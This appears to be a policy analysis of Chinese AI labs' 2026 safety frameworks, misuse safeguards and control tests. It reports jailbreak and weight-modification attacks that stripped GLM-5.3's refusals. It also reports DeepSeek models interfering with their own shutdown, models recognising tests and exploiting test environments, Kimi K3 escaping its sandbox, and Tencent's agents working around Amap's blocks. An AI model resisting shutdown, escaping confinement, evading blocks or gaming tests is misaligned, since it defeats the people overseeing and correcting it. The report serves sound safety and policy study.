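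DeepSeek could also change its policy. According to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, it will review the policy at least once a year and update it when regulation changes significantly or new risks require it. Reviews are sensible because tests go out of date quickly, but they also let a company weaken a promise that has become a commercial burden, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge in February 2026. Liu doubts that companies in such a competitive market will strictly follow safety promises they wrote themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

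On paper, the policy brings DeepSeek much closer to the American companies, and it should earn a better grade than the F that DeepSeek got for safety frameworks in the summer. DeepSeek has yet to publish the tests that would show whether it also deserves a better grade for risk assessment.

### The other labs

Signing the Seoul commitments has evidently been a poor guide to what a Chinese lab would publish. DeepSeek now has a framework even though it never signed, while Z.ai, which did sign, had none in June.

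| Lab | December 2024 pledge | Safety framework | Outside evaluator hired or invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Signed | Published 3 December 2026 | Concordia |
| Z.ai | Signed | None on 3 June 2026 | Concordia |
| Alibaba | Signed | None on 3 June 2026 | None known |
| Tencent | Signed | A threshold for biological risk; no full framework known | Alice and Fangcun |
| ByteDance | Signed through Volcano Engine | None known | None known |
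| MiniMax | Signed | None known | None known |
| Moonshot | Not a first signatory | None known | None known |

"None known" is weak evidence that a lab has no framework, particularly for the four labs the institute did not grade. Some may have internal policies, as DeepSeek perhaps did before December. But an unpublished framework is of little use to a customer or a foreign government, because nobody outside the company can hold it to the framework.

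Alibaba is the most surprising gap in what the labs have promised and published. Its Qwen models are among the most widely downloaded in the world, and the institute says that both the Qwen team and the company's security team do safety work. Alibaba could start to close the gap by writing down what those teams already do.

Hiring outside evaluators has spread faster among Chinese labs than publishing safety frameworks, and Metro Libre describes it as becoming common in recent months. The most extensive of these evaluations known so far is Concordia's report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which covered five risk areas and found substantial improvements between the April and August versions.

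A lab can hire an outside evaluator faster than it can build a testing team, and the evaluator's name may reassure customers who have never heard of the lab's own researchers. Hiring an evaluator also commits the lab to less than adopting a framework does, because the lab doesn't have to say in advance which results would make it delay a release.

DeepSeek promised not to revise or block the findings. Neither Z.ai nor Tencent is known to have made the same promise. If a lab can ask for changes before publication, a favourable report is weaker evidence, because readers cannot tell what the evaluator left out.

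## Safeguards against misuse, and how well they hold

A lab can filter its training data, train its model to refuse dangerous requests, or screen requests on its own servers, but only data filtering is likely to offer much protection once the weights are public. People can then run the model on their own computers, where the lab's screening doesn't apply. Refusal training is part of the weights, but people who have them can often reverse it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute. To get around data filtering, a user has to teach the model the missing skill, which takes suitable data, computing power and some expertise, so filtering will deter amateurs more than government hackers.

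Filtering training text may not be enough, because a model can also become good at hacking through practice. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 but expanded the later training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reported that the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. The company said the model's cyber abilities had improved faster than it expected.

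### Four releases between August and November 2026

Four Chinese labs announced new safeguards or restrictions alongside a leading model in these months. Nearly everything known about the safeguards comes from the labs themselves.

| Model | Launch | Weights | What the company announced | Outside test of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August | Published later in August | Security review, refusal training, filters, monitoring, warnings to affected projects | By Anthropic, a competitor |
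| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October | Promised by 4 November | Cyber material removed from training | None known |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 4 November | Promised for later | Cyber training limited to defensive material | Fangcun and Alice hired; no results known |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 16 November | Withheld | Upgraded security measures | None known |

Z.ai held back the weights for only about two weeks, but Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but it can enforce this only on its own service unless it leaves those functions out of the published model.

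Z.ai also tried to give defenders a head start. Working with Chinese security teams, it found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects and rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity, My Big Plunge reports. When it announced the model, it had publicly disclosed 53 and was still notifying the projects affected by others. The low number of disclosures isn't a failing, because it is normal to keep a flaw secret while its owner repairs it. But two weeks is very little time to repair more than two thousand flaws, especially for volunteers, and after that anyone could download a model that could probably find many of them.

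Anthropic then tested how well GLM-5.3's own safeguards held. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model refused a direct malicious request. With simple changes, however, Anthropic got it to engage 64 per cent of the time by one method and 92 per cent by another. When Anthropic modified the weights, the refusal rate fell from above 90 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent on two of three sets of harmful requests, while the model's general scientific ability stayed broadly similar. Several developers released modified versions within days of the launch, so an attacker would not have to do this work.

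Anthropic says that the same techniques did not produce these results with its safeguarded Claude models. The company competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, so it had an interest in finding weak safeguards. But Z.ai or any independent laboratory can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3, because its weights are public.

Moonshot and Tencent chose a safeguard that is harder to remove. Moonshot took cyber-related data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and practice tasks, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

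This comparison is useful because it measures the safeguard's effect, not just whether Moonshot had one. The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the model still succeeded at about four tasks in five and outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without reversing it. The unrestricted version scored near the top of the scale, so a harder test might show a larger effect. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores when it announced them.

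Moonshot also said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest aim, since it would still allow Moonshot to publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed American one.

Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent trained Hy4 on material about finding and fixing software flaws but excluded material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). This doesn't cleanly separate defence from attack, because attackers also have to find a flaw before they can exploit it. And defenders use penetration testing every day, so the filter makes Hy4 less useful to some legitimate customers.

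Tencent's internal specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software, and in the company's tests the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Tencent promised to publish a report on the tests with the model's weights, and Berliner Zeitung, in *Tencent Hy4*, expected both within days of the launch. If the report compares Hy4 with an unfiltered version, as Moonshot did with its model, outsiders will be able to judge how much the filtering achieved.

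### Did Alibaba close Qwen4-Max for safety or for sales?

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without open weights, though earlier Qwen flagships had them (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Ding and Anderson include that decision in an account of Chinese labs making their models less useful to hackers. But according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, Alibaba's only comment on weights in its press release was a promise that smaller open models would follow soon.

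Some evidence points to a safety motive. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* links the model's upgraded security measures to concern about the cyber risks of open weights. Ding and Anderson also say Alibaba's recent model has weaker offensive cyber abilities. But a model that is worse at hacking is safer to publish, so this gives Alibaba less reason to keep the weights private.

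The commercial case for withholding Qwen4-Max is simpler. Anyone who wants to use the model has to buy access, at $1.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to it and $4.50 per million it produces. TecAdmin says many competing flagship models cost more. The smaller open models can still attract developers, some of whom will later pay for the larger one. The lab leaders whom Graylin met in Shanghai said Alibaba had also withheld models for business reasons before.

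Sales were therefore probably Alibaba's main motive for withholding Qwen4-Max's weights, though the draft export restrictions may also have contributed. A dangerous-capability test showing that the model was too risky to publish would be good evidence that safety was the motive instead, but Alibaba had not published a technical report or a model card at launch.

Alibaba's motive for closing the weights doesn't change how much protection this provides today, but it affects how long the protection is likely to last. If Alibaba closed them to increase sales, it may release the weights of its next flagship model when a competitor's free model starts taking its customers.

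### Chinese and American models in outside tests

The older results were poor. In July 2025 CAICT, the government-affiliated institute, published safety evaluations of nine Alibaba models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, it rated two of the 15 as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model released that year produced harmful content at three times its usual rate when testers tried to induce it. The ratings don't show whether Chinese models were worse than American ones, because CAICT included no American models. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025 and found that DeepSeek's were less secure. All the labs have since released newer models.

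By June 2026, some Chinese labs had clearly done more than others to prevent misuse. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, tried a well-known, three-year-old attack that worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. DeepSeek's failure is more informative than the other labs' success, because a lab can train a model to resist one famous attack without making it much safer in general.

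CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a better comparison because CAISI gave Chinese and American models some of the same tests. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without extra filters, as an attacker could, but tested the American models with the filters that the public encounters. This is a fair comparison of what each model would do for an attacker, but a less fair comparison of the companies' efforts, because CAISI did not test any filters on Z.ai's own service.

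GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public attacks worked best against it. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required developing a working attack on part of a web browser. Security researchers do this kind of work legitimately, so a lab that blocked it completely would lose customers among them. An American company can offer such help only to organisations it has checked, but Z.ai cannot do this once people have downloaded its model.

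The gap with American models was clearest in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so some of GLM-5.2's answers may have been useless for making a weapon.

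GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking through instructions hidden in emails or documents. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. When CAISI tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as closed American models. The contrast with biology fits the idea that labs work hardest on the safeguards their customers want.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had weak safeguards against cyber misuse when the British and American institutes tested it in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. The institutes switched off the American models' filters to measure those models' full ability, so this test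 cannot compare their safeguards with Kimi K3's.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the models can do. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had not managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models averaged 20. Results for GLM-5.3 soon weakened that argument. In Anthropic's tests, it developed complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. These tests may have counted success differently from ExploitBench, but they showed that a model anyone could download performed nearly as well as one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

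DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro was also easy to misuse. In the evaluation DeepSeek paid for, Concordia ran 36 sets of tests, seven of them on resistance to attack. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the model's safety scores fell by 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia tried to get past its restrictions. Good scores under ordinary conditions therefore don't show that the model can resist a determined attacker. The model did better than the human reference level on some biology tests, although Concordia did not conclude that it could help with every stage of making a weapon. V4 Pro also remained behind the most advanced models in the dangerous capabilities Concordia tested.

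The public record may omit some tests, possibly including CAISI tests of the newest Chinese models. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do. A member of Congress later asked the department about reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments (Khanna, 2026).

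### Misuse outside the laboratory

CrowdStrike found that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which is better evidence of a real problem than any laboratory score. Ding and Anderson, who describe the finding briefly, do not say how much the model helped or how many of the attacks succeeded. They also give no comparable figure for American models, which people misuse too, so the finding can't show that DeepSeek's safeguards are worse than its competitors'. It would help to know whether the hackers used DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have closed their accounts, or ran the model themselves.

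Price may be part of the attraction for attackers. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro at the advertised price, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. V4 Pro did not get as far as the Claude models, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. AISI also found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of the open models.

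Moonshot reviewed its Kimi agents in September 2026 after they gave dangerous answers about assassinations and biological weapons, Mint reported. The models should have refused, so the failure was serious even if some of the instructions would not have worked. Moonshot may have tightened its protections against biological misuse afterwards, but the restrictions it announced for Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month concerned hacking.

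## Tests of whether the models stay under human control

An AI agent doing an ordinary job can cause harm if it keeps going after someone tries to stop it, even with no attacker involved. Request filters and refusal training do little about this, because nobody has asked for anything harmful. The harm may also start inside the lab, which gives a company different reasons to prevent it.

Even a purely selfish lab should want its AI agents to stay within their limits. They work on the lab's own machines, sometimes on the code for its next model, and an agent that exceeds its limits can ruin weeks of work. By contrast, the lab may lose nothing when a stranger misuses its model.

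How well a lab's self-interest protects the public depends on how severe the loss of control is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but not enough for the US government to count it as a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. Much of the harm from a deviation falls on the lab itself, through lost work or a quarrel with another company. The harm from the other two would fall almost entirely on other people, so the lab's self-interest protects the public least from the most dangerous failures. But the safeguards overlap, so monitoring that catches an agent visiting the wrong website might also catch the early stages of something worse.

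Labs also have a commercial reason to tolerate some disobedience. They train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and customers like an agent that keeps going when something blocks it. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun AI's chief scientist, told Global Times that such training can lead models to strategies their developers did not anticipate. People would call such a strategy an improvement in an exercise with clear rules, but in real use it may cross a limit. Dong concludes that training alone cannot solve the problem and that companies also need to monitor models while they run.

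Chinese rules do not yet require labs to test whether models used only by their own staff stay under human control. California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice both address loss of control, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes. Most of the evidence on Chinese labs comes from outsiders' tests of released models, which show how a model tends to behave but not what the lab would do if it misbehaved.

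### Concordia's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the most complete of these tests, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, in late November 2026. Concordia designed and ran the tests for a fee that it had agreed with DeepSeek in advance and that did not depend on the outcome. DeepSeek paid but had no veto, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

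The report covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compares the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia had access to the model only through an API, so it could study the model's behaviour but not its internal activity.

Concordia AI found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period. But it interfered with its own shutdown in 40 per cent of the relevant cases when run without added safeguards, and in 12 per cent with them.

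According to ChinaTechNews, the added safeguards are on the provider's side, so someone who downloads the weights gets the model that interfered in 40 per cent of cases and would have to build their own protections. A large company might do that, but a hobbyist running an agent overnight probably won't. Unlike with misuse, the person at risk may be the user.

The tests deliberately set up a conflict between finishing a task and being switched off, which most users will rarely create, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often V4 Pro resists shutdown in everyday use. Still, 12 per cent is a poor result for an emergency shutdown. People tend to need one in unusual situations, and an operator running many agents would have to expect some of them to ignore it.

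For now, gaps in the model's abilities limit the danger. If an agent blocks a shutdown command but can't copy itself elsewhere, its owner can still cut the power or close the account. V4 Pro trailed the best open and closed models in all five areas, but Concordia AI warns that lower capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in use.

DeepSeek's risk policy, published about a week later, may not give this warning enough weight. Based on Concordia's findings, the August V4 Pro would probably be at L1 for loss of control, which would exempt it from the red-line analysis. Although the policy also covers a model's inclinations, a model that resisted shutdown in two out of five cases could apparently stay at L1 as long as some other open model was more capable.

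The report also contains favorable results for DeepSeek. With the added safeguards, V4 Pro did as well as comparable open-weight models or better. The August version was also worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor, because its attempts were easier to spot. This matters for control because a person supervising an agent relies partly on what the agent reports about its own work. The August version avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor did, but still clearly less often than the other models.

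Concordia AI is cautious about its own results because its logs showed that the model often recognised that it was being tested, particularly in the standard tests of shutdown resistance and of misbehaviour by agents. The shutdown percentages could therefore be too high or too low. A model that detects a test may behave unusually well, or it may treat the scenario as a game in which resisting shutdown has no consequences.

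The other caution is that in some tests the model tended to look for the answers directly, or to exploit weaknesses in the test environment, instead of solving the problem. Concordia found few cases in which this gave the model an exact shortcut, so it probably didn't distort the scores much. But the tendency is evidence about control, because a model that looks for ways around a test may also look for ways around a company's restrictions.

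### What changed when Fangcun added an instruction

Fangcun ran its 34 tests of V4.1 Flash-1017, a newer and smaller DeepSeek model, between 4 and 25 October 2026. DeepSeek released the model on 17 October, so the earliest tests were presumably of older versions, which Fangcun used for comparison.

In one set of tests, the model received a warning that it was about to be shut down. It disabled the shutdown software 39 per cent of the time, The Straits Times reports. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent.

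| Evaluator and model | Condition | How often the model interfered with shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia, V4 Pro (August) | No added safeguards | 40% |
| Concordia, V4 Pro (August) | Added safeguards | 12% |
| Fangcun, V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warning of shutdown only | 39% |
| Fangcun, V4.1 Flash-1017 | Told to allow shutdown | 2% |

The two firms tested different models in different ways, so the near match between their higher figures is probably a coincidence. The differences within each pair of figures are more informative. Concordia changed what surrounded the model, and Fangcun changed what the model had been told.

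Fangcun's result suggests that the model had no fixed tendency to keep itself running. If it had, one sentence would hardly have made such a difference. A simpler explanation is that the model treated the shutdown as another obstacle to its task until somebody said the shutdown was allowed. Fangcun's researchers similarly say that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution" when work stalls or the model gets a bare warning.

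This is encouraging because adding an instruction takes almost no work or computing power. DeepSeek could include one by default in its hosted service, and could train later models to behave as if they had received it. A competitor could copy this in an afternoon. A lab that neglected such an easy fix could not blame competition or a shortage of chips.

But the measure depends on somebody remembering to include the instruction. People who run downloaded weights write their own instructions, and an agent that starts other agents may not pass this one on. The model also doesn't follow every explicit instruction, as when it stopped another agent's program during a long task. So the 2 per cent figure may hold only in a short, simple test, where the instruction is recent and nothing else competes with it.

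Fangcun also found that, in long tasks, the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions. But it did better than earlier V4 models in tests involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools, and Global Times reports that it approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, says the test was meant to draw attention to problems common to large models, not to single out DeepSeek. That is plausible, and it means these results alone cannot show that Chinese models are harder to control than American ones.

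### When a model recognises the test

Like Concordia, Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to know that it was being evaluated. Neo Research, the Singapore laboratory, had measured this tendency in several models by June 2026. It used a version of a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or its continued operation are under threat. The Next Web gives these scores for evaluation awareness:

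| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 39% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 17% |

Neo Research attributed V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning. In its written reasoning, the model recognised the fictional scenario as a test of its alignment, but it was not sophisticated enough to act on this consistently. The score seems to combine noticing a test with changing behaviour because of it, and V4 Pro apparently did badly at the second part. Its low score is therefore not reassuring evidence that it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

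If that is right, DeepSeek's score should rise as its models improve, even if the company does nothing wrong. Concordia's finding that the August version often recognised tests would fit this. Neo Research must have tested an earlier version, but the two firms measured awareness differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

A high score doesn't prove bad behaviour either. Claude scored highest, and Anthropic probably does more work on this problem than any Chinese lab. Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research, said that Western labs such as Anthropic had invested heavily in alignment research aimed at this kind of risk, while Chinese labs had concentrated on capability. Even if that is true, Claude's good behaviour in a test is no easier to interpret. The American labs have the same measurement problem, perhaps in a worse form, and are spending more to solve it.

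Researchers can reduce the problem by examining what happens inside the model as well as what it writes. Open weights help because a university in Singapore or California can study a DeepSeek model's internal activity without asking DeepSeek.

### Kimi K3 and the zoo entrances

In two incidents in 2026, Chinese-made models or Chinese-run agents went beyond what their operators intended. Neither incident did serious damage, and both would count as deviations at most.

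In August, the American company Frontier Security said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left a closed environment for cybersecurity tests and reached information outside it. Frontier Security was running the test in an environment built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) reports that the environment had been set up wrongly and that the model did not hack any third party.

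The escape is weak evidence against Moonshot. The testers were responsible for confining the model, and they warned that other strong reasoning models with the same access could probably escape too, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. But it shows that Kimi K3 would take an unintended way out if it found one during a difficult task. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had already done so, with worse results.

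However, Moon points out that the American incidents involved unreleased models, whereas Kimi K3 was already public. An American company could restrict its model until it understood what had happened. UK AISI and CAISI noted that Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. Frontier Security made its announcement after that date, when Moonshot could do little about copies on other people's machines.

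La Nación listed Moonshot among the companies that had disclosed such incidents, but the announcement came from Frontier Security. Moonshot did not immediately answer questions from Reuters.

The second incident involved agents that Tencent was using to test other companies' models. A group of researchers called Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts by the agents between 28 September and 8 October to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The agents were trying to find out which entrances people commonly used at Chinese parks, museums and zoos. When Amap blocked their routine requests, the agents tried other ways to get the information, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*.

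Most of the attempts failed or returned nothing useful. Some produced information, including visitor arrivals at Chengdu Zoo, but Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main defences. The researchers could not tell whether any agent had read the results or finished its task.

Tencent replied two days after the group published its report. According to the Indian Express, this was apparently the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged such an incident.

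The subject was trivial, but the same failure of supervision could matter elsewhere. The attempts went on for eleven days, averaging about 250 a day, while Tencent was testing the models and should have been watching them closely. Either its monitoring missed the traffic or nobody treated it as a reason to stop. Because the models came from other companies, Tencent could not rely on its own training, so the limits on their internet access were more important.

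Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* calls it remarkable that loosely organised hobbyists uncover so much of this behaviour and argues that companies should not leave the job to them. Swarmchasers doubted that the problem was limited to Tencent and thought there were probably more undiscovered groups of agents on the internet. That is a guess, but hobbyists can only find agents that leave traces on public services, so they would miss any that misbehaved entirely inside a company's network.

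### What the labs do inside their own walls

ByteDance has gone furthest in assigning staff to this work. In October 2026, its research unit, Seed, set up a separate department for alignment and preparedness. Yan Lin runs it and reports directly to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that staff from the existing responsible AI team and some members of the chat-model team moved into it. The department will work on the safety of agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

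Seed was reportedly the first Chinese frontier lab with a department of this kind. Lianhe Zaobao also reports that other labs had mostly put alignment work under general corporate compliance. This fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai in July. A department that reports to the head of research can raise problems that no regulator has mentioned.

The team's size and resources are less clear. Seed planned to hire ten researchers at first, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* says the team will get computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models, which would be a very large commitment for a company short of chips. ByteDance's own statement, as quoted in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, promises resources and support in keeping with frontier research,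 which is too vague to show how much computing power the team will get.

The planned research includes test environments for agents and tools for monitoring and explaining what models do, all of which are suited to supervising agents inside the company. But the recruitment notice only describes what ByteDance hopes to build. The company has not said that it already monitors its own staff's agents or that the new department could stop a training run. Seed gives a partly commercial reason for the work, saying that safety and alignment will determine whether models can be used at scale. This supports the view that labs have their own reasons to act, at least where an unreliable agent would be hard to sell.

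There is little evidence about internal monitoring elsewhere. Tencent said it was strengthening its monitoring, so it presumably had some before October. The Future of Life Institute briefly credits Z.ai for internal monitoring, while the levels in DeepSeek's policy don't cover internal use. No Chinese lab is known to have published an account like OpenAI's of how much of its agents' activity it monitors and how quickly someone must respond to an alarm.

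No leading Chinese lab seems to report incidents routinely, either. Tencent's admission followed an outside report, and Moonshot left the explanation to others. The small number of known Chinese incidents is poor evidence that Chinese labs have better control of their agents, because a lab that doesn't monitor its agents will have very little to report. Chinese labs may also run fewer agents, or weaker ones. If a Chinese lab began to disclose more incidents, that would probably mean its supervision had improved.

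No leading Chinese lab is known to have paused training or held back a finished model for fear of losing control of it. The measures Ding and Anderson described in November all concerned hacking, as did Z.ai's short delay in August. No Chinese lab has acknowledged an accident on the scale of those that led OpenAI to pause, so perhaps none has yet had the same reason to pause.

The labs could find out sooner whether they have such a reason. Dong told Global Times that if AI takes a larger part in developing the next generation of AI, supervision may have to extend to the development process. Stan reports that Tencent had outside firms examine Hy4 before its release. A lab could bring in such a firm a few weeks earlier, before its own engineers start using a model, to test whether the model would accept shutdown.

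## Whether the safeguards of 2026 followed government pressure

Chinese labs announced most of their safeguards between August and early December 2026, when Chinese and foreign governments were also unusually active. Ding and Anderson write that the labs released models with weaker hacking abilities "following a government proposal" to ban exports of such technology, and Infobae repeats that account. Many readers will take "following" to mean "because of", a reading that the dates support much better for some labs than for others.

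### The order of events

| Date (2026) | What a lab did | What a government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | | The European Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 after a security review and delays the weights | |
| Late August | | The Commission sends its first requests for information, some of them to Chinese companies |
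| September | Moonshot reviews its Kimi agents; Z.ai works with Concordia | |
| 14 September | | A Chinese standards committee publishes AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| 25 September | | Washington announces an AI dialogue with Beijing |
| October | Tencent promises tighter control of its agents; ByteDance sets up a safety department | |
| 16 October | | China publishes draft export restrictions, and interim registration takes effect |
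| 24 October | Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro with cyber material removed from training | |
| Early November | | China's planning commission promises faster safety standards |
| 4 November | Tencent releases Hy4 with cyber training limited to defence | |
| 16 November | Alibaba releases Qwen4-Max without weights | |
| 25 November | Concordia publishes the report that DeepSeek paid for | |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy | |

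Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) dates the draft to Friday 16 October. The Indian Express reports that the announcement came on Saturday of the following week, and ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) carried the news on Sunday 25 October.

Z.ai acted nine weeks before the draft. Ding and Anderson date the release of the weights to August, though a 22 October headline, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), could suggest that Z.ai released them only then. In either case, the review came before the draft.

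### Eight days is too short

After filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, Moonshot had to finish training the model and needed an unfiltered version for comparison. A company short of chips could hardly do this for a model of about 3 trillion parameters in eight days, so Moonshot must have decided to filter the data before the draft came out, probably at least several weeks earlier.

The draft could have caused the filtering only if Moonshot knew about it in advance. This is possible, since Chinese labs help write technical standards, and a ministry planning controls on large models would have good reason to consult the companies that build them. But there is no public evidence that anyone warned Moonshot. The same reasoning applies to Tencent, which also filtered the training data for Hy4 and released the model 19 days after the draft.

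The draft may have had more influence on what the two companies said about their filtering. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. A company that has publicly removed hacking material from its training data can argue that neither rule covers its model. Regulators planned to take comments for a month, according to ChinaTalk, and both launches fell within that month. Moonshot used its announcement to argue that open-weight models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The argument was presumably aimed in part at officials deciding how strictly to treat open weights.

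Alibaba's decision is different because a company can choose to withhold weights as late as the day before a launch. The draft also gave Alibaba a reason to withhold them. AsiaOne reports that the restrictions would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through an API. Alibaba could therefore sell foreigners access to Qwen4-Max from its own servers in China without a licence, whereas publishing the weights might require one. The draft explains this decision better than it explains any of the labs' other measures.

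But Moonshot faced the same draft and promised to publish its model's weights on 4 November, even though the model was well above the proposed threshold of 2 trillion parameters. The two labs made opposite decisions, so the draft must have left them a choice. Alibaba's commercial reasons probably explain the difference.

The draft exempts weights that are already public, which may have encouraged Moonshot to release its weights sooner. However, the interim registration covers exports that a company has begun but not completed, so Moonshot may still have had to register the release. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this registration in earlier revisions of the export catalogue.

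### Other reasons the order can mislead

If a lab adopts a safeguard before a rule is issued, in order to shape or forestall the rule, government pressure still caused the safeguard. Z.ai's review might be an example, since Beijing had issued a policy on AI agents in May and was paying more attention to the subject.

Governments also react to labs. Two months after Z.ai disclosed how good GLM-5.3 was at finding software flaws, the commerce ministry proposed restricting AI tools that find such flaws. Z.ai's disclosure may have influenced the draft, since the officials writing it would have had good reason to think about GLM-5.3.

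Finally, stronger models could have prompted both the safeguards and the government's measures. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) argues that Beijing promotes technology as a source of growth when it feels technologically weak, and reasserts control when it feels strong. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, similarly told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees AI's cyber capabilities as strategic assets, as Chinese models reportedly catch up with American ones. Better models also frighten the people who build them, so labs and officials could have acted within weeks of each other without either responding to the other.

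### Five explanations compared

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits each measure.

| Measure | Chinese rule in force | Chinese rule expected | Foreign market | Recent incident | Rising capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's review and delay | Poor | Weak | Possible | Strong | Strong |
| Moonshot's filtering | Poor | Weak for the filtering, better for the publicity | Possible | Strong | Strong |
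| Tencent's filtering | Poor | Possible | Possible | Strong | Fairly strong |
| Alibaba's closed weights | Weak | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak | Unclear |
| DeepSeek's policy | Poor | Possible | Strong | Fairly strong | Fairly strong |

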